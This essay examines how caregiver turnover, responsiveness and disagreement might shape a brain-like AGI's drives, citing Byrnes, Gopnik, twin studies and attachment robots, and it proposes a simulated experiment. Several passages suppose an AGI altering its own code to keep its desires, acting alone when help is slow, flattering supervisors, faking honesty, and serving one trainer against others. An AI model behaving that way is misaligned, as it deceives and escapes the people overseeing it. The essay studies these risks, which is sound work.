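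Programmers could give a brain-like AGI any reward function they liked. Byrnes describes two broad approaches. In the first, programmers choose what the AGI should want, such as to design a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and shape its rewards to produce that goal. In the second, they copy the drives behind human kindness, perhaps leaving out spite and the lust for power, and let the AGI's goals develop from those drives and its experience. Caregivers matter more under the second approach because they supply much of that experience.

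Byrnes considers two social drives especially useful. Sympathy would reward the AGI when people feel good, but sympathy alone might lead it to strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. A drive for approval would reward the AGI when people think well of it. Byrnes believes that in humans this drive grows into pride in being honest or helpful, which can restrain someone even when nobody is watching.

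He thinks that love and loneliness depend on other brain circuits, and sees little use for them in making an AGI safe. An AGI built to his current plan might therefore want a developer's approval without becoming attached to her.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI's drives have to be human-like. On this view, the AI only needs to behave safely whenever it has an opportunity to do something dangerous. An AGI might manage this by following rules, without any social drive that an inconsistent caregiver could disturb. But the essay concedes that some worries remain. For example, an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful course of action that its rules allow.

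### Why a loving family is not enough

Newcomers to the subject often suggest raising an AGI in a loving human family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that someone often ended up badly injured. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety writer, likewise argued that children respond to kind but firm parents because evolution gave them that response. A machine that cares only about making paperclips would still care only about paperclips, however happy its childhood.

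This shows that upbringing alone is not enough, but it may still have a large effect on a creature with suitable drives. For example, responsive care made nursery chimpanzees more cooperative with people.

Another reason Byrnes doubts that childhood matters much is that a brain-like AGI would never stop learning. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but after she grows up and moves away, she may adopt quite different habits and beliefs that suit her new surroundings better. An AGI at work in the world might likewise outgrow what its first trainers taught it.

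He treats this only as a starting point. People who grow up in very different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life. An AGI might also do something irreversible, or alter its own code to preserve its current desires, before later experience could correct them. Early care would therefore matter most if the AGI became powerful soon after its training.

### The case for upbringing

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks AI researchers should learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that people have always faced the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an intelligent agent want what its makers want, because they have always had children. Programmers cannot simply write human goals into a machine, because people often do not know what they want, and their goals conflict and have to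 change as the world does. Good caregivers pass on their values while giving children enough protection to try out new ones.

Gopnik stresses that many people besides parents have always cared for children, and that care usually grows out of particular relationships. Both are true of forager camps. Her example of raising an AI is Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people bring up intelligent programs and have to decide when to guide them and when to let them choose for themselves.

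Her account is better at explaining what caregivers do than why a machine would respond to it. Her standard of success is also risky for an AGI. When children reject some of their parents' values, a culture can adapt, and no single child can force the new values on everyone, but a powerful AGI might be able to.

In 2017, Jilk and colleagues avoided the first problem by proposing to give an AGI human-like drives before raising it in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but may not be practical. He thinks a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a human brain, so that 20 years of experience would take about a week. Thousands of hours of live conversation would then take far longer than the rest of its training, and companies that skipped the conversation would get ahead.

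He suggests that the AGI might learn mostly by watching videos of people, with labels that tell it whom to admire. Alternatively, ten copies of the AGI could each talk to a different person for an hour and then pool what they had learned. A child with ten caregivers usually gets less time with each, but each copy could have one person's full attention. No one knows whether an attachment to a particular person would survive the pooling.

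### Six predictions

The evidence from children, animals and chatbots suggests six predictions about an AGI that wants approval and sometimes needs help. Each is an inference and depends on a particular mechanism.

**Many caregivers should do little harm if a few of them stay.** Dozens of developers could come and go as long as perhaps four stayed in regular contact with the AGI throughout. BaYaka infants get most of their care from their mother and about four others. The prediction assumes that the AGI has an attachment drive that makes particular people a source of comfort, and that it can recognise those people.

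**Long periods without an answer should teach the AGI that help is unreliable.** This requires only that it learn from results. Suppose the AGI asks for help whenever

chance of an answer × value of the answer > cost of waiting

Suppose an answer is worth 10 points to the AGI and waiting for one loses it 5. If staff answer 95 percent of requests by day and 40 percent at night, asking brings an expected 9.5 points by day and 4 at night, so the AGI asks by day and acts alone at night. An AGI that could not tell day from night, and asked equally often in both, would expect an answer 67.5 percent of the time, worth 6.75 points, and would keep asking at night too.

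Some children in orphanages stopped seeking comfort, but kibbutz infants who slept communally often clung to their mothers. An AGI could react either way, and withdrawing would be more dangerous if it meant the AGI stopped checking with people before it acted.

If an AGI ran 1,000 times faster than a human, ordinary delays could feel very long to it. A 25-second wait for a reply would be about seven hours of its own time, and an eight-hour night would be about 11 months. Developers could avoid the overnight wait by pausing the AGI when they went home.

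**Constant turnover should weaken ties to particular people.** This assumes that the AGI has an attachment drive, recognises individuals and remembers them between meetings. If nobody stayed long enough for the AGI to become attached to them, it might treat everyone alike, as many children from the London nurseries did. That could help it treat users impartially, but it could also make it as willing to follow an intruder as one of its developers. If Rutter was right about bonds, one lasting tie would protect it against the effects of most later departures.

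**Supervisors who disagree will probably teach the AGI to adapt to whoever is on duty rather than to do what is right.** If one supervisor rewards frank criticism and another rewards reassurance, an AGI that can tell them apart does best by giving each what she wants. The chatbots in the experiments by Williams and colleagues did something similar with simulated users. Rules that every supervisor enforces are more likely to become general habits or, if Byrnes is right, a matter of pride. With an unfamiliar supervisor, an AGI that had learned a general rule would still follow it, while one that had only learned what each supervisor allows would test what the new one allowed.

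**Less contact with each caregiver should give other AIs more influence.** Kibbutz children's houses weakened parents' influence on schooling and may have strengthened peers' influence. An AGI's peers might be copies of itself that think equally fast. During an hour's conversation with a developer, an AGI running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 hours, most of them spent waiting. If it spent a twentieth of that time talking to other AIs, it would talk to them for 50 hours.

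Spending time with copies of itself could affect an AGI's values only if its social drives responded to AIs as well as to people. Byrnes thinks human drives respond to cues such as faces and speech, so programmers might be able to limit an AGI's drives to human cues. He also believes people learn a great deal by watching those they admire. A human the AGI admired might therefore influence it more than a copy it spent far more time with.

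**Depending on many people for approval should reward ingratiation.** Byrnes points out that people may sometimes approve of the AGI when it isn't being honest, so honesty may be a less consistent part of these occasions than approval itself. Seeming honest may also be easier to learn than being honest, because a person's immediate reaction depends on how the AGI comes across. The infants Hrdy describes, who had to charm several helpers, faced a similar incentive but didn't need to deceive anyone.

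More supervisors would also make deception harder to catch. If the AGI contradicts itself in two conversations and supervisors take conversations at random, the chance that the same person hears both versions is one in two with two supervisors and one in ten with ten. Supervisors could reduce this problem by comparing notes.

Byrnes would prefer honesty to grow from an inborn dislike of confusion. An AGI that enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain them clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He admits the plan is convoluted and does not know whether it would be stable in a very powerful AGI.

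The table shows how the predictions change if the AGI lacks an attachment drive or cannot recognise individuals.

| Prediction | No attachment drive | No recognition of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| A stable core protects | Lapses | Lapses |
| Unanswered requests make help seem unreliable | Holds | Holds for people in general |
| Turnover weakens ties | Lapses | Lapses |
| Disagreement teaches who is on duty | Holds | Lapses unless other cues reveal the shift |
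| Other AIs gain influence | Holds | Holds for AIs in general |
| Many approvers reward ingratiation | Holds | Weaker, with the same flattery for everyone |

The outcome would also depend on what the AGI retained from day to day. If developers restored it from the same saved copy every morning, none of the six effects could build up. If it kept its habits but no memory of particular people, the right-hand column would apply.

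Byrnes's plan leaves out an attachment drive, so the two predictions about lasting ties would not apply to an AGI built that way. Replacing a developer would then do harm mainly if the new developer answered less promptly, enforced different rules or missed deception that the previous one would have caught.

### What twin and adoption studies imply

All this may exaggerate the importance of caregivers. Twin and adoption studies suggest that ordinary differences between homes have little effect on adult personality. Barlow (2019) explains the logic of the twin comparison. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so greater similarity between identical twins points to genes. If both kinds of twins are equally alike, the shared home is the likelier reason. In the simplest version of the calculation, with r for the correlation between twins:

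- genes = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)
- shared home = 2 × r for fraternal twins − r for identical twins
- unique experience and measurement error = 1 − r for identical twins

If identical twins correlated .50 on a trait and fraternal twins .25, genes would account for half of the variation, unique experience and error for the other half, and the shared home for none. Researchers report roughly this pattern for personality. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* adds that identical twins who grew up apart are about as alike as those who grew up together. If parents have so little effect on personality, a developer's work schedule may not have much effect on an AGI's.

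One reply is that these studies mostly compare homes where the same parents stay. The psychologist Mike Stoolmiller argued in 1999 that adoptive homes vary even less than ordinary ones, which makes the home look less important in adoption studies. If every child in a study has a lasting caregiver, the study cannot show what happens without one. Children adopted from Romanian orphanages after six months had lasting problems, so upbringing can matter outside the ordinary range.

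But unusual care does not always have lasting effects. Sleeping communally on the kibbutz was well outside the ordinary range of care, yet adults who had done so as children differed little from others. The behaviour-genetic evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a well-run rota would permanently change an AGI's character, though it gives little reason to dismiss the effects of rearing an AGI among strangers who seldom respond to it.

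The shared home also affects some traits more than others. In a 2003 twin study by Bokhorst and colleagues, it accounted for about half of the differences in whether infants were securely attached. Researchers who combined data on adult twins and adoptees found that it explained 26 percent of the variation in traditionalism, 14 percent in harm avoidance and 10 percent in feelings of alienation. The figure for traditionalism is especially relevant because developers would presumably care more about an AGI's values than about whether it was outgoing.

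Gopnik raises a different objection in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). A protected garden lets many kinds of plants thrive, and she thinks a secure home likewise lets siblings develop in different ways. If good parenting makes siblings less alike, a twin study would count its effect as unique experience. This is possible, but siblings would also show little similarity if parenting had no effect. To tell the difference, researchers could check whether children with more protective parents vary more than other children.

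Even the genetic estimates are less settled than the twin formula suggests. *The Lost Study* (Joseph, 2013) discusses a 1998 adoption study that found no genetic relationship between the personalities of birth parents and their 240 adopted-away children. Genes that act only in particular combinations could explain why twins resemble each other more than parents and children do. Weaker evidence for genetic influence does not by itself support a larger role for parenting.

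Byrnes's essay *Heritability* (2025) treats guessing someone's adult traits and judging whether a parenting intervention could work as separate questions. The distinction matters for an AGI because programmers could train 1,000 copies with the same drives. Any differences among the copies would then come from experience or chance, so the heritability of those differences would be zero, even if the drives largely determined what every copy was like. Percentages from twin studies therefore do not carry over to AGI, but the studies still give reason to suspect that a learner's drives limit what its caregivers can teach it.

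### Would one trainer be safer?

A single permanent trainer would avoid any trouble caused by turnover and disagreement, since she would never contradict a colleague and would remember what the AGI had told her last month. But if she worked 40 hours a week, she would be absent for the other 128, so the AGI would spend about three quarters of its time alone unless she paused it. She would also have no colleague to correct her mistakes or blind spots.

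The worst danger is that an AGI loyal to one person, whose approval it cares about above all, might help her against everybody else. A sufficiently capable AGI could give her more power than any human assistant could. She would be unlikely to discover the problem by testing the AGI herself, because its obedience to her would look like good behaviour. The AGI might also obey an impostor who imitated her voice.

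Byrnes suggests that programmers might be able to choose directly whom an AGI admires, by adjusting how positively it thinks of each person. This could keep it from admiring somebody cruel, but anyone who controlled that setting could also make the AGI admire her. A large team would be little protection if one member could secretly change whose approval counted most.

Children of single parents do not usually grow up to help their parents harm others. They also want the approval of friends and teachers, and they can imagine feeling ashamed in front of absent people. Byrnes notes that some people care how Jesus or even a cartoon character would judge them. A lasting relationship with one trainer would therefore be less dangerous if the AGI also cared about other people's opinions and had learned that nobody, including its trainer, was entitled to its help in harming others.

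A small permanent team is a better starting point. Kibbutz infants with more secure ties tended to develop better, so there is little reason to think one relationship has to crowd out the rest. Four trainers could provide continuity, cover for one another and notice if the AGI favoured one of them. They might still teach it to put their company's interests above the public's, so people outside the company would need to test for that.

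### Attachment in software and robots

Researchers have already built simple programs with something like an attachment drive. In the 2000s, the cognitive scientist Dean Petters wrote simulations in which a software infant balances exploring against staying near its carer. The infant learns from how promptly the carer responds and adjusts how far it strays. A program can therefore use a caregiver as a secure base without human feelings, as long as its designer supplies the drive for closeness.

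Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues did something similar with a robot in *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions* (2012). They put a Sony robot dog on a children's play mat. The control program tracked the robot's arousal as a number, which rose when it saw too many new things. When the number got high enough, the robot called for its human caregiver. Comfort lowered the number, and the robot went back to exploring. The caregiver's behavior strongly affected what the robot learned about the mat.

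The researchers also asked adults to look after a "needy" robot that called often and an "independent" one that called less. The adults gave the needy robot more care and liked it better. In later work, the group let a robot become more or less needy depending on how responsive its caregiver was, so the robot's neediness and the caregiver's attention affected each other. A robot that learned which calls worked on which person would resemble the infants in Hrdy's account.

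These experiments are mainly about responsiveness. Research on inconsistent trainers comes from a different part of AI. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith and colleagues estimated whether an action was right from a trainer's approvals and disapprovals. If d is the number of approvals minus disapprovals and C is the chance that any one piece of feedback is correct, then:

chance that the action is right = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

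When C is 0.8, an action with two more approvals than disapprovals is right about 94 percent of the time. In tests on Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated trainers, the method worked well when feedback was infrequent or sometimes wrong.

But if two trainers always disagree, d stays at zero and the formula gives 50 percent however many times they respond. The formula treats their disagreement as error, which makes sense if one of them has pressed the wrong button. If they want different things, the learner can predict their feedback only by keeping a separate record for each trainer, and so it also learns to track who is on duty.

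### A test that changes one thing at a time

Small artificial agents would allow an experiment that nobody could do with children. Researchers could give identical agents drives for comfort and approval, then raise them in a simulated world with simulated caregivers. Each caregiver would have a different face and voice but run on the same program. A replacement would therefore be as responsive as her predecessor and enforce the same rules, which is almost impossible to arrange in a real nursery. The groups might look like this:

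| Group | Caregivers at any time | How long each stays | Requests answered promptly | Rules they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 4 | All of training | 95% | All |
| More caregivers | 12 | All of training | 95% | All |
| Turnover | 4 | A tenth of training | 95% | All |
| Slow responses | 4 | All of training | 50% | All |
| Disagreement | 4 | All of training | 95% | Two thirds |

Having 12 caregivers instead of four would also cut the agent's time with each by two thirds. A sixth group could have 12 caregivers and three times as much training, which would restore that time. If agents with 12 caregivers did worse only with the shorter training, too little time with each caregiver would be a better explanation than the number of caregivers.

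After training, researchers could frighten each agent while a familiar caregiver and a stranger were both within reach, and record where it went. They could offer it a risky, irreversible action and see whether it asked first. They could also test whether it still followed the rules under an unfamiliar supervisor, and whether it told the truth to a caregiver who held a mistaken belief. Finally, they could add other agents with different habits and see whom it copied.

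Researchers would need nearly 400 agents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size found among former kibbutz children. Six groups would require about 2,400 training runs, each with different random events. That is feasible for small agents, but not for anything as complex as a human brain.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment without the attachment drive. Turnover should no longer affect where a frightened agent goes, but slow responses should still make the agent less likely to ask before acting. If turnover had the same effect with and without the drive, attachment would be the wrong explanation for its effect.

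The main risk is circularity. If programmers write a drive that fades whenever a caregiver leaves, turnover will weaken attachment because of how they wrote the drive. They should therefore set the strength of the drive using data from human infants, and rely most on results they did not build in, such as whether the agent flatters a new supervisor or asks before doing something it cannot undo.
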